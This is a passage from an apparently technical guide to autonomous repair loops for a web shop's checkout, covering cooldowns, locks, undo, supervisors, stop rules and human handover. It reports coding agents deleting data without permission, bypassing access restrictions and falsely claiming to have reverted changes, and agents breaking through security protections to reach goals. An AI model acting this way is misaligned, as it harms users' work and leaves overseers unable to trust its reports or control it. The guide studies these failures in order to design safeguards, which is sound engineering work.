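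A 20-minute cooldown between releases prevents this. The loop can then release at most three patches an hour, at minutes 0, 20 and 40. The cooldown should allow for slow deployments. If one takes 12 minutes instead of 5, the reading at minute 20 still includes 7 minutes of the old code. A safer cooldown is a 15-minute wait that starts when ordinary code confirms that the patch is live.

A cooldown prolongs the fault when the first repairs fail. Suppose only the third patch works. It goes live at minute 45 with the cooldown, but at minute 15 in a loop that releases every 5 minutes. At 3,000 orders an hour, about 57 more orders would be lost to the voucher fault in those extra 30 minutes, or 1,500 if the checkout had failed completely. This comparison overstates the faster loop's advantage, because that loop would have to choose its second and third patches with almost no evidence about the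 first. Still, it shows why a cooldown should never delay a rollback of the loop's own last patch, and why returning to an earlier version is usually the better first step in a complete outage.

The shop can shorten the wait by counting only orders that the new version handles, which keeps old failures out of the average. It can then wait for a set number of orders rather than a set time. If the fault still breaks 4 percent of orders, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5 percent after 74 orders. That takes a minute and a half by day, but about an hour and a half at night, when the shop takes fifty orders an hour. A fixed 20-minute wait is therefore longer than necessary by day and much too short at night, unless the loop places test orders. The 74 orders test only whether the known fault is gone. New damage, such as a slow memory leak, can take longer to appear, so Malik's system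 keeps monitoring for regressions during a further "bake-in period".

A cooldown limits how fast the loop releases patches, but not how many it releases in total. A loop limited to three patches an hour can still release 72 a day, so it also needs the cap on attempts per service described earlier.

### One loop at a time

A cooldown works only if nothing else changes the checkout during the wait. If two loops act within the same 20 minutes, one reading reflects both changes, so the effect of each repair can't be measured separately. The loops may also trigger further repairs in each other, like the interacting managers described earlier.

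Undoing one repair can also erase another. Suppose a loop saves a copy of the checkout's settings and lengthens a timeout. A second loop then corrects a wrong payment address in the same settings. When the error rate rises, the first loop restores its saved copy, and the wrong address returns. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a proposal for making agents' work reversible, requires that aborting one agent not undo the effects of another. In *ACRFence* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues surveyed problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and found that undo in the code editor Cursor could revert the work of unrelated agents.

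The usual remedy is a lock, which gives one loop exclusive permission to change a component. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for groups of agents, uses a global lock and gives priority to urgent tasks, while Malik's agents lock individual devices. In the shop, one lock should cover everything that affects the same tracked metric, including the checkout and the voucher service. The loop should take the lock before it saves the old state and hold it until it has decided whether to keep or undo the repair.

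Locks need an expiry time in case the loop that holds one crashes. But a slow loop may resume after its lock has expired and write an outdated change, as the slow Enactor did in the AWS outage. To prevent this, the lock service can issue a higher number with each new lock, and the deployment system can reject any change whose number is lower than the highest it has received. The deployment system also has to enforce the lock, because an old autoscaler won't request one. Engineers should be able to override the lock.

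### Stratus: undo whatever makes things worse

Stratus, the operations agent from the SREGym tests above, combines a lock with undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call its rule transactional no-regression. Each attempt at a repair works as follows:

1. The mitigation agent takes the lock and records the system's current state.
2. It runs a sequence of at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The score is infinite if the whole system is down.
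4. If the score is no higher than before, the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

In one of the paper's examples, emptying a machine raises the score from 12 to 18, but the score then falls to 9, so the agent keeps the change. In another, upgrading to a faulty program raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings the score back to 15.

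The guarantee follows by induction. The agent keeps a repair only if it does not raise the score, where lower is better, and otherwise undoes it, which restores the previous score. However many repairs the agent tries, the score after each attempt is therefore no higher than when the agent detected the failure. This lets the agent try repairs that might not work.

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that no attempt exceeds the command limit. The proof also treats the system as unchanging between the agent's actions, whereas real traffic grows and real faults spread. It covers only the states that other agents see between attempts, so customers who use the service while the score is 30 are not protected.

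To make undo dependable, Stratus refuses any action that has no matching undo. It also replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This approach works well on Kubernetes, which stores a description of each component's intended state and continually adjusts the component to match. Restoring the old description usually restores the component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still hard in practice for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

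For the checkout, the loop should apply the rule at the end of the cooldown, because right after deployment the 15-minute average still measures the old code and almost any patch would pass as "no worse". The loop should also keep a source patch only if it improves the score. Otherwise useless patches build up, as in the slow drift described earlier.

Stratus successfully mitigated simulated incidents at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and colleagues credit undo-and-retry with much of its success on complex problems. Stratus did worse at mitigation when a third benchmark, SREGym, added harmless disturbances, possibly because a temporary disturbance raises an alert and makes the agent undo a good repair.

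In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise Stratus for coupling reasoning too tightly with execution, which they say makes it unsafe and brittle on long tasks. The criticism is partly fair, because although Stratus's detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, its mitigation agent plans a repair, carries it out and evaluates the result. AOI's planner cannot run commands. One agent runs read-only commands for it, and another makes changes from an approved list.

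AOI solved 66.3 percent of 86 AIOpsLab tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 41.9 percent for the previous best system. The whole design differed, so the result doesn't show that the separation caused the gain. When a command fails, AOI's executor analyses the failure and writes a corrected command, but any harm from the original remains. A repair loop could therefore use both separation and undo.

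### What a rollback leaves behind

Reverting the voucher patch restores the old checkout, but some customers have already paid too much. The shop also has to compensate for those overcharges by sending refunds. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it. To abort a task, the system would then restore saved versions where they exist and run compensating actions for the remaining changes.

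Later work can also block a rollback. If one patch adds a field to the order record and a second patch reads it, reverting only the first patch breaks the second. *DART* (2026), a study of recovery in agents that use structured tools, concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient. The system also needs to test explicitly whether a rollback is compatible with the work done since the checkpoint.

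Many agent frameworks can return an agent to a checkpoint. This restores its conversation and sometimes its files, but not outside records, such as a bank's. If the agent sent a refund after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of it and may send it again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with a small open model and simulated services. All ten restored runs repeated an action that had already taken effect, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

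Payment services usually guard against repeats with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If the same key arrives twice, the service acts once and returns the earlier result. This relies on the sender repeating the request exactly, as conventional programs do. A language model instead writes the request again from scratch. It may make up a new reference number, or call a refund a "price correction" after calling it a "voucher refund" the first time. If the key is new, or if software calculates the key from the wording, the service treats the requests as two different refunds and pays both.

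Ordinary code should therefore build the key from facts that stay the same, such as the order number and the incident, and store it outside the checkpoint before sending the request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues instead propose a log of irreversible actions, with a second model that judges whether a new request repeats a logged one. They had not yet built this system, and the second model could also make mistakes.

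### When a request succeeds but the reply is lost

Duplicates can happen even without a rollback. Suppose the bank pays a refund but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout, and if it simply retries, it pays the customer twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that checks whether an action has already taken effect before allowing a retry. The 300 trials used one Gemini Flash-Lite model in a simulated environment, with two tasks: activating a customer's account and sending exactly one welcome message, and recording an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, agents that retried without checking produced duplicates in 72 percent of the account runs and 76 percent of the invoice runs. With the wrapper, both rates fell to 20 percent. Success on the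 account task rose from 64 to 100 percent.

The baseline was weak by design because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking, so a separate comparison is more informative. Agents that only retried succeeded about 58 percent of the time, those that checked but never retried about 80 percent, and those that did both about 72 percent. The gap between the last two may be chance, but checking clearly mattered more than retrying. The check has to cover the whole result, since an invoice can exist but have the wrong amount. It also has to allow "unknown" as an answer, because some systems are slow to show a change that has already happened.

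*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's ability to do a task separately from its ability to recover when something goes wrong. It runs each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, using mock versions of services such as payments, databases and cloud platforms. In the main study, two small Llama models attempted 12 workflows in 2,880 pairs of runs, and the fault was always a lost reply. The models completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7 percent of the pairs where the normal run had succeeded. Simple retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3 percent of trials.

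Newer models still had this problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79.2 percent of the normal runs, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21.5 percent of the cases they could otherwise handle. Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table shows recovery rates for these two models on the four workflows where faults could occur at all three times.

| Method | Before the change begins | Partway through | After the change, reply lost |
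|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before the change begins, retrying is safe and no other approach works better. Faults partway through a change are the hardest to handle. Checking the system's state helped in only one of the four workflows, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and move on to the next step. In the others, a leftover lock file blocked the agent, or the agent could not see the half-finished work. A loop therefore needs permission to clean up a partial change as well as a way to detect it.

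Idempotency keys did little in these tests because most of the mock services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 workflows recognise repeated keys, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33 to 97 percent and duplicates disappeared. Production rates will differ because the benchmark has few workflows and injects one fault at a time. But the size of the improvement suggests that a team should check which of its services support idempotency keys before letting a loop call them.

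### Failures of coding agents in ordinary use

In real use, agents have caused harm that no rollback could repair. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 public problem reports from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789. Human reviewers confirmed 547 of those as safety failures during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, and rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity.

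In 134 cases, the agent carried out a destructive operation, such as deleting code or data without permission. In 100, it bypassed an access restriction. Data loss followed in 170 incidents. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, destroying 23 days of work. More than 65 percent of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which are also the tasks a repair loop performs. That share may partly reflect how often people use agents for these tasks.

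Agents also falsely claimed to have undone changes. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without changing what was already there. The model edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The model then reported that it had reverted the file, but the change was still in place. In 86 incidents, agents claimed to have done something without evidence that they had. After any rollback, ordinary code should therefore compare the restored files with the saved version instead of relying on the model's report.

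In these incidents, the model took the harmful action, though a person had given it access. The study cannot show how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and people mostly report bad experiences.

### A network operator's account

Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports much more favourable results. After several months in production, the agents resolved over 90 percent of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5 percent of cases involved a needless repair, and none of those affected customers. A small percentage of attempts triggered automatic rollbacks, all of which finished within their time limits.

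The agents follow playbooks that the system derives from watching engineers. They mostly change device settings, which are close to ideal for undo because the system can save and restore them in one step. Operators can also extend the agents' authority one category of incident at a time. The account therefore supports letting agents make operational repairs to familiar faults on their own, but it provides little evidence about source code patches.

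Malik doesn't report the number of incidents or actions, so the absence of harm is hard to interpret. No harmful cases in 100 actions could still mean a true rate of about 3 percent, while none in 10,000 would put it below about 0.03 percent. Independent evidence is scarce. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed studies of cloud system reliability and scaling and found that only 15.8 percent of those with a clear type of evidence used production data or deployments.

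### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American systems failed within a week. Microsoft 365 email stopped working for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide, and customers of several banks had trouble with transactions. Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also went down. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried patches for flaws found by AI had caused the failures.

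Botched patches are a better-supported explanation for some of the failures than for others. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to the NSA and bank outages. Most of the organisations blamed system upgrades that went wrong, but administration officials said that the outages were not connected. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the secretary of homeland security blamed new technology on top of very old computers. Officials agreed that it was not a cyberattack, and *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the secretary of state denying a "systemic attack".

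In these accounts, AI models found the flaws, and people decided which patches to install and when. Nobody has reported that a language model released a patch by itself, and it is unclear how many of the patches a model wrote. The outages are therefore evidence of what can happen when flaws turn up faster than an organisation can test and stage the repairs, not of how autonomous repair loops behave. One security director told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the same known flaws.

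Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. With the 20-minute cooldown from the checkout example, releasing 1,400 fixes one at a time would take over 19 days without a break, while 170 would take less than two and a half days. Microsoft instead ships its fixes in bundles. But when a bundle causes an outage, nobody can tell immediately which fix is responsible, and removing the whole bundle reopens every flaw it closed.

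## Stopping a harmful loop and handing over to people

Undoing a bad repair and enforcing a cooldown between repairs don't help much when every repair is based on the same wrong diagnosis, because the loop will undo one attempt, wait, and make the next. A supervisor, a separate and simpler component that watches the loop from outside, then has to disconnect it. The system also needs a fallback mode, a fixed and conservative way of running until a person takes over.

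### AdaptGuard

*AdaptGuard* (Heo and Abdelzaher, 2009) describes such a supervisor for conventional adaptive servers. Every adaptation loop relies on an assumption about how the system responds to its corrections, and a software fault can make that assumption false. AdaptGuard tries to anticipate the resulting instability and identify the "runaway" loop causing it. It then disconnects that loop and uses open-loop control (fixed settings that ignore measurements) "until further notice". It needs no prior model of the system.

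*Performance composability*, a doctoral dissertation by Heo (2011), describes the attribution step as finding the "vicious cycle" that causes the problem. Engineers can look for such cycles when they first connect the components, as in the sign test described earlier. AdaptGuard is for the cycles they miss, such as those that depend on undocumented behaviour in rare conditions. Heo adds that a regular software update can invalidate the original assumptions. In the dissertation's case study, an admission controller clashed with a Linux mechanism for preventing livelock, a state in which a machine is so busy receiving network traffic that it does no useful work.

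The sign test suggests one way to catch a runaway loop without a model. An admission controller turns requests away to shorten the wait for the others. If it turns away more and more requests while the wait keeps growing, its corrections may be making the wait longer. A surge of visitors would produce the same pattern, so the supervisor could hold admissions steady for a few minutes to distinguish the two causes. If the wait stops growing, the loop was probably responsible.

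Heo and Abdelzaher injected various software faults into systems run by typical adaptation loops and report that AdaptGuard anticipated instability. Those loops only adjusted settings, so a fixed setting can easily replace them. A supervisor can disconnect a language model just as easily by revoking its credentials, but the model's last patch keeps running. The supervisor therefore has to choose which code to run as well as which settings to use. For the checkout, the fallback might be the last release a person approved, with enough servers for a busy Saturday and no automatic changes.

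It is also harder to tell which loop is responsible when several share a system. In *WASL*, Pervaiz, Das and colleagues report that independently developed adaptive modules still interfere with each other on shared cloud infrastructure. If the checkout has a lock, the supervisor can see which loop last held it. Without a lock, the supervisor should first suspend the loop that writes code, because a shop can usually manage for a few hours without new patches, but perhaps not without its autoscaler.

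### Simplex and the point of no return

The Simplex architecture decides when to switch to a fallback controller based on what that fallback can handle. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) explains that the architecture pairs a complex controller that has not been fully verified with a simple, verified one. Verified decision logic switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave its safety envelope. In RSimplex, the paper's extension of the design, the envelope is a set of states that the simple controller can keep the system inside from then on.

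The paper's example is a cart that balances a pendulum, which must stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical. Switching at exactly 0.3 radians would be too late if the pendulum were already falling, so the decision logic has to switch while the simple controller can still recover.

The retry storm described earlier has a similar point of no return. The server handled 35 requests per step, and the overload sustained itself once about 140 requests were waiting. A fallback that restores the old settings but does nothing about retries works if the supervisor switches to it at 100 waiting requests, but fails at 200. To work at 200, it would also have to refuse some incoming requests.

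Simplex can fail when the controlled system changes, because engineers calculate the envelope from a model of the undamaged system. For example, damaged wheels on the cart increase friction. Any patch from a repairer that edits code can cause the same problem. If a patch slows the server to 32 requests per step, the overload sustains itself once about 128 requests are waiting, so a supervisor set to act at 135 acts too late.

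RSimplex therefore adds a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from the model, and switches controllers if the estimate passes a threshold. The guarantee requires known bounds on these departures, a minimum time between physical failures, and working sensors and actuators. It also assumes that software faults occur only in the complex controller. A repair loop can meet the last condition only if its language model cannot alter the supervisor, the fallback or the measurements they use.

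The supervisor doesn't need to understand how the complex controller makes its choices. Ng and Kim designed a monitor that rejects destabilising controllers proposed by a learning algorithm. Their proof holds for any learning method, but it covers only linear systems, so it doesn't apply to a checkout.

For a loop that writes code, the closest equivalent of a verified simple controller is an old release with a long record of working, plus a few tested rules such as refusing excess traffic, though a good record is weaker evidence than a proof. The envelope consists of all the states from which that release could resume service. The model would take the system outside it by deleting the old release or by converting every stored order to a format that only the new code can read. Neither action might change the error rate at the time, so the supervisor has to check actions before they run and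 refer any that would disable the fallback to a human operator for a decision.

### MoD2: watching the loop's assumptions

Tong, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Timely and Accurate Detection of Model Deviation in Self-Adaptive Software-Intensive Systems*, present MoD2, which watches for drift between the controller's model and the real system. One of their test systems is a small water treatment plant, where the controller assumes that opening a valve for a given time will change the level in a tank by a certain amount. A worn valve or a network attack can change that amount well before any tank overflows. MoD2 works as follows:

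1. Engineers fit a model to the system in advance. They record how strongly the loop's actions normally affect it and how much this effect varies.
2. On each pass, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an earlier estimate with noisy new measurements, updates the estimated effect and its uncertainty.
3. MoD2 calculates the probability that the true effect is outside the range in which control theory guarantees the controller's behaviour.
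4. If this probability is too high, a switch hands control to a simpler "mandatory controller", which meets the minimum requirements less efficiently.
5. Once the abnormal situation has passed and the system has a new fitted model, the original controller takes over again.

The earlier web server calculation gives an example of such a range. If an action has m times the effect that the designer assumed, a loop with gain g has an actual gain of m·g. With a measurement one step late, the loop is stable only if m·g is between 0 and 1, so for g = 0.5, m must be between 0 and 2. If the filter estimates m at 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that the true value is above 2 is 2 percent. At an estimate of 1.9 with the same standard deviation, the chance is 31 percent. A supervisor that acts at 25 percent would then disconnect the loop, possibly before any growing swings appear.

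Tong and colleagues simulated faults in the water plant, a web auction site and a video encoder. They compared MoD2 with a detector that monitors only the system's outputs. The table shows the share of time each system spent misbehaving after a fault, with the output detector's results taken from the better of its two settings.

| System | No supervisor | Output detector | MoD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
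| Water treatment plant | 14.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Web auction site | 61.1% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Video encoder | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The output detector did slightly better than MoD2 on the video encoder because faults disturbed the output immediately. MoD2 did better on slow faults. In the main comparison, it missed at most 2 percent of faults and raised false alarms in at most 3 percent of runs. MoD2 assumes that only the effect of the loop's actions drifts, and Tong and colleagues say that detecting drift in several parameters at once is an open problem.

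Code repair has no single number like m, but a supervisor can still check the repairer's assumptions. Before each release, the model could record a specific prediction, such as "errors on expired vouchers will stop, and no other price will change". Ordinary code would then compare the prediction with the result. If a model's predictions are normally right four times in five, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.8 percent. A run like that is a good reason to disconnect the loop, even if the error rate looks normal. The shop can also send the voucher supplier a test request every few minutes and check that the reply has the format the code expects.

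### Whether the last good version still works

An old release may be unable to read data saved by a newer one. Suppose release 41 of the checkout stores a discount as a number. The loop then writes release 42, which stores a reason with each discount, such as "expired" or "unavailable". A day later the supervisor brings back release 41. New orders go through, but the refund page crashes on every order saved by release 42.

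To avoid this, the loop can spread the change over several releases. Release 42 reads both formats but still writes the old one, and release 43 starts writing the new one. Once release 43 has saved an order, the fallback has to be release 42, because release 41 can't read that order. "Last known good" should therefore mean the newest trusted release that can read everything now in the database.

Dependencies cause similar trouble. An old release may use an expired password or a library that is no longer on the servers. It may also contain a security flaw that a later release fixed, so the supervisor needs a list of releases it must never restore. If an outside supplier has changed its replies, no old release will help, so the shop needs a reduced service, such as a checkout that doesn't accept vouchers and tells customers how to claim the discount later. With the figures used so far, about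 5 percent of orders carry a valid voucher and just under 4 percent an expired one, so more than nine orders in ten would go through as usual.

People should know whether the fallback works before an outage. Every night, ordinary code can start the fallback on an isolated copy of the current data, place test orders and open some of the previous day's real orders. If the test fails, the loop should lose its permission to release patches until a person has repaired the fallback. Heo's warning about regular updates is a reason to repeat the test after each update.

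### Stop rules for the checkout

The supervisor needs rules that ordinary code can check. The limits below are starting points for a shop that takes 3,000 orders an hour during the day, and each shop would have to adjust them.

| Rule | Trigger | Code that runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Worse after two repairs | After each of two successive repairs, and before any undo, the error rate is at least two points above its level before the first | Fallback |
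| Repeated patch | A new version matches an earlier one from the same incident and is not a deliberate rollback | Last version that passed its checks and did no harm |
| Forbidden change | A patch touches anything except the checkout's own source files | Current version, without the patch |
| Spent budget | The loop has made three releases in a day, or spent an hour or $50 on one incident | Current version, or the fallback if errors are above their original level |

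The two-point margin in the first rule allows for chance variation. The 15-minute average covers 750 orders during the day. If the true error rate stays at 4 percent, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about one point. Without a margin, two repairs that changed nothing would both appear to make things worse about one time in three, and the shop might give up vouchers for no reason. With the margin, a single repair that changed nothing appears that harmful about one time in forty. At night, 15 minutes brings only 12 or 13 orders, so the rule has to use test orders.

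One disastrous repair should be enough to stop the loop. If a patch makes half of all orders fail, 500 orders will fail during a 20-minute cooldown. The supervisor should therefore act immediately if more than 20 of the last 100 orders have failed. It should apply similar limits to the difference between what customers paid and what they owed.

A loop may attempt a forbidden change for a legitimate reason, for example if the fault is in another team's code. Blocking the patch would prevent the harm, but the loop would then probably look for another way to clear the alarm by changing the files it may edit. It is better to stop the loop and ask a person whether the fault lies outside those files.

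When a rule trips, the order of the next steps matters:

1. The supervisor revokes the loop's credentials and ends its sessions, including those of any helper agents.
2. It takes the lock on the checkout with a new, higher number, so that the deployment system rejects any change still on its way.
3. It switches to the fallback if the rule requires it.
4. It pages a person and attaches the record of the incident.

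If the third step came first, the loop might treat the missing vouchers as a new fault and patch the fallback. Just telling the model to stop would also be an unreliable first step.

The supervisor can also fail, so the loop's permission to release changes should expire after five minutes unless the supervisor renews it. If the supervisor crashes, the loop can still investigate, but it can't change anything once its permission expires.

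### Who may restart the loop

MoD2 refits its model and then automatically returns control to the original controller. A code-writing loop has no equivalent step, so its language model and diagnosis stay the same while it is disconnected. If a timer reconnected it, the loop could make the same repair, trip the same rule and alternate repeatedly with the fallback. A person should therefore restart it, with credentials that neither the loop nor any other agent can use.

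If the loop stopped because it spent its budget or repeated a patch, the on-call engineer can restart it after reading the record and writing down why the next attempt should go differently. If it stopped over a forbidden change, the owner of the files the patch touched also needs to agree. After two stops in a week, the service owner should decide whether to restart it. An engineer woken at night may be tempted to restart the loop just to get back to sleep, so a loop restarted at night should only be allowed to investigate and draft patches. It can regain permission to release the next day, after a person has approved its first patch.

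### Agents as first responders

The stop rules assume that ordinary code will call a person. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes leaving that to the agent. Tane argues that teams set alert thresholds, write runbooks and organise rotations around the scarcity of human attention. They ignore weak signals, such as a 3 percent rise in response times, because waking an engineer for each one would take too much of that attention. Agents remove that constraint, so a team could run thousands of checks instead of fifty. The agent would investigate every alert, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled.

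Tane sells a product based on this idea, but the proposal's first step is cautious. A team picks its noisiest alert and gives an agent read-only access. For two weeks, the agent posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often people find something the agent missed. Anthropic already uses Claude as first responder for failures in the systems that build and test its code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes are most often pull requests, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys.

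Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the ones they can't. Tane expects an agent to page a person in those cases, whereas Hochstein expects it to attempt a repair and make things worse. In Hochstein's scenario, people join only after several failed attempts. They then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have changed. They may even have to work against agents that are still making changes.

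The checkout could get into this state within an hour. Suppose the voucher supplier is overloaded and returns empty values for some valid vouchers. The loop's first patch treats an empty value as no discount, which clears the errors but overcharges customers. When complaints arrive, a second patch retries each failed request up to three times, which increases the overload. A third patch reuses old replies, so some expired vouchers start working again. An engineer who joins now sees vouchers succeed and fail apparently at random, with little to suggest that the supplier is overloaded. When the engineer removes the retries, more vouchers fail and the loop puts the retries back.

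The repeated-patch rule would stop the loop at that point, and the check on prices should have stopped it after the first patch. The engineer also needs a single switch that disconnects every agent from the checkout, and should use it before diagnosing anything. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers ended the connection errors by switching off automatic failover.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise a problem it can't solve. The evidence so far favours Hochstein, who doubts it will. In the AgentAbstain tests described earlier, models often went ahead with tasks they should have declined. Hochstein also points to the OpenAI agents that broke through security protections in July 2026 to reach their goals, which no reasonable colleague would do. Hochstein thinks more capable models may become harder to predict, because their behaviour will get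 more complex without becoming more human.

This objection does not apply to much of Tane's proposal. An agent that only investigates and opens pull requests does not change the live system, so an engineer who joins late faces only the original fault. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can act without approval, which Tane's design also allows for some fixes. For those fixes, a supervisor should decide when to call a person, and the agent should also be able to page someone itself.

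### Whether people can still take over

Tane wants engineers to judge proposed fixes instead of searching for causes, but engineers acquire much of their judgment by searching for causes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest, including emergencies. Operators then lose skills they rarely use, although taking over from a failing automatic system demands more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

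Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the control can no longer keep up. The retries in the voucher example hide the fault for a while by turning some failed lookups into slow ones.

Later studies support the concern about skill, with some qualifications. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction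 to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed. Neither study involved software engineers, but diagnosing an outage is more like the mental tasks the pilots found hard than like controlling an aircraft by hand.

Suppose eight engineers share 40 incidents a year, or five each. If a loop resolves 90 percent of them, the remaining four are likely to be the hardest, and each engineer handles one every two years on average.

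Engineers can stay partly in practice if the team sets the loop to read-only one week in eight and lets them handle that week's incidents, though recovery will be slower in those weeks. They can also write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's, which takes a few minutes and shows mistakes by either the agent or the engineer. Drills should include disconnecting the loop and running the shop on its fallback, because an engineer who has never done either will hesitate to do it on a busy Saturday.

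### What the handover record contains

Skill is of little use to an engineer who can't find out what the loop did. In Google's *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, a podcast episode on reliability, one guest describes complex agents as difficult to debug and trace. A full transcript doesn't solve this, because nobody can read hundreds of commands during an outage. The record should begin with what the engineer needs first. For the voucher incident, it might contain:

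- **The present state.** Release 42 has been running since 20:52 with vouchers switched off. The supervisor has disconnected the loop.
- **Every change.** The loop released three patches. The entry for each gives its time, its hash, whether it is still in force and how to undo it.
- **Measurements.** The error rate, prices paid and supplier response times appear before and after each patch, with the number of orders behind each figure.
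- **Effects that a rollback won't reverse.** The shop overcharged 212 customers and has refunded 14 of them. The bank has not confirmed one of those refunds.
- **Explanations considered.** The record lists each one with the evidence for and against it, including tests that the loop never ran.

Ordinary code should compile the first three items, and as much of the fourth as it can, from the deployment system, the tool calls and the bank's records, since agents' own reports can be wrong. The model can write the last item, which should stay at the end and be labeled unconfirmed, because an engineer who reads a confident explanation first may spend the first half hour looking in the wrong place.

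Anthropic's team keeps a running file of past incidents that lists the cause, the fix and a lesson from each. Claude reads it before every new investigation. One entry, which Claude wrote after an engineer made an assumption from a configuration file, advises querying the data before theorising. Claude also writes daily and weekly summaries so that the next engineer on duty can pick up the work. The team revised the format of its status reports several times before people found them readable, so other teams should settle their own format during drills.

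## Testing the loop and judging its record

Release checks test one repair at a time. Before a loop is allowed to act alone, its owner also needs to know how often the whole system of model, prompt, tools and supervisor causes harm, and how it behaves when its parts fail.

### A run on a healthy system

The simplest test is to run the loop on a system with no faults, so that every edit is a false repair. The team should count how often the loop changes anything and, separately, how often a change breaks something. Only the harmful changes count towards the damage rate, since a needless edit that leaves every price the same just wastes time.

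Suppose the team runs 300 independent trials and finds no harmful edit. If the true damage rate is d, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − d)^300. This falls to 5 percent when

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95 percent upper bound on the damage rate is therefore about 1 percent. A single harmful edit in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. In the earlier example of routine reviews, where 99 percent of the components were correct, a pass fixed more than it broke only if the damage rate was below about 0.8 percent. Showing that would take about 370 trials without a harmful edit.

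Normal operation produces healthy trials too slowly. The most sensitive night trigger for the checkout fires in 9.5 percent of healthy hours, so at eight night hours a day, collecting 300 false alarms would take over a year. The team can instead replay recorded hours on a copy of the shop. The trials should cover the usual causes of needless calls, such as a chance cluster of failures, trouble at a customer's bank, or an alert about a fault that an engineer has just fixed. Outdated reports are common. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49 percent of bug reports.

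The test copy has to match the real working conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left 65 percent of already fixed bugs alone, but this fell to 50 percent when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the change history and the prepared test environment. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code lowered its share from 60.5 to 36.5 percent.

Agents over-edit much less when there is something to fix. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that about 11 percent of the code in an average agent's patch was unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in developers' own patches for the same tasks. Outside test files, agents typically changed only 9 percent more lines than developers did. Needless editing therefore seems to depend more on when a loop calls the model than on how much the model writes when it fixes a real fault.

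### Why repeated trials count for less

The 1 percent bound holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the team creates 30 situations and runs each one ten times. If the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the team has 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to 9.5 percent.

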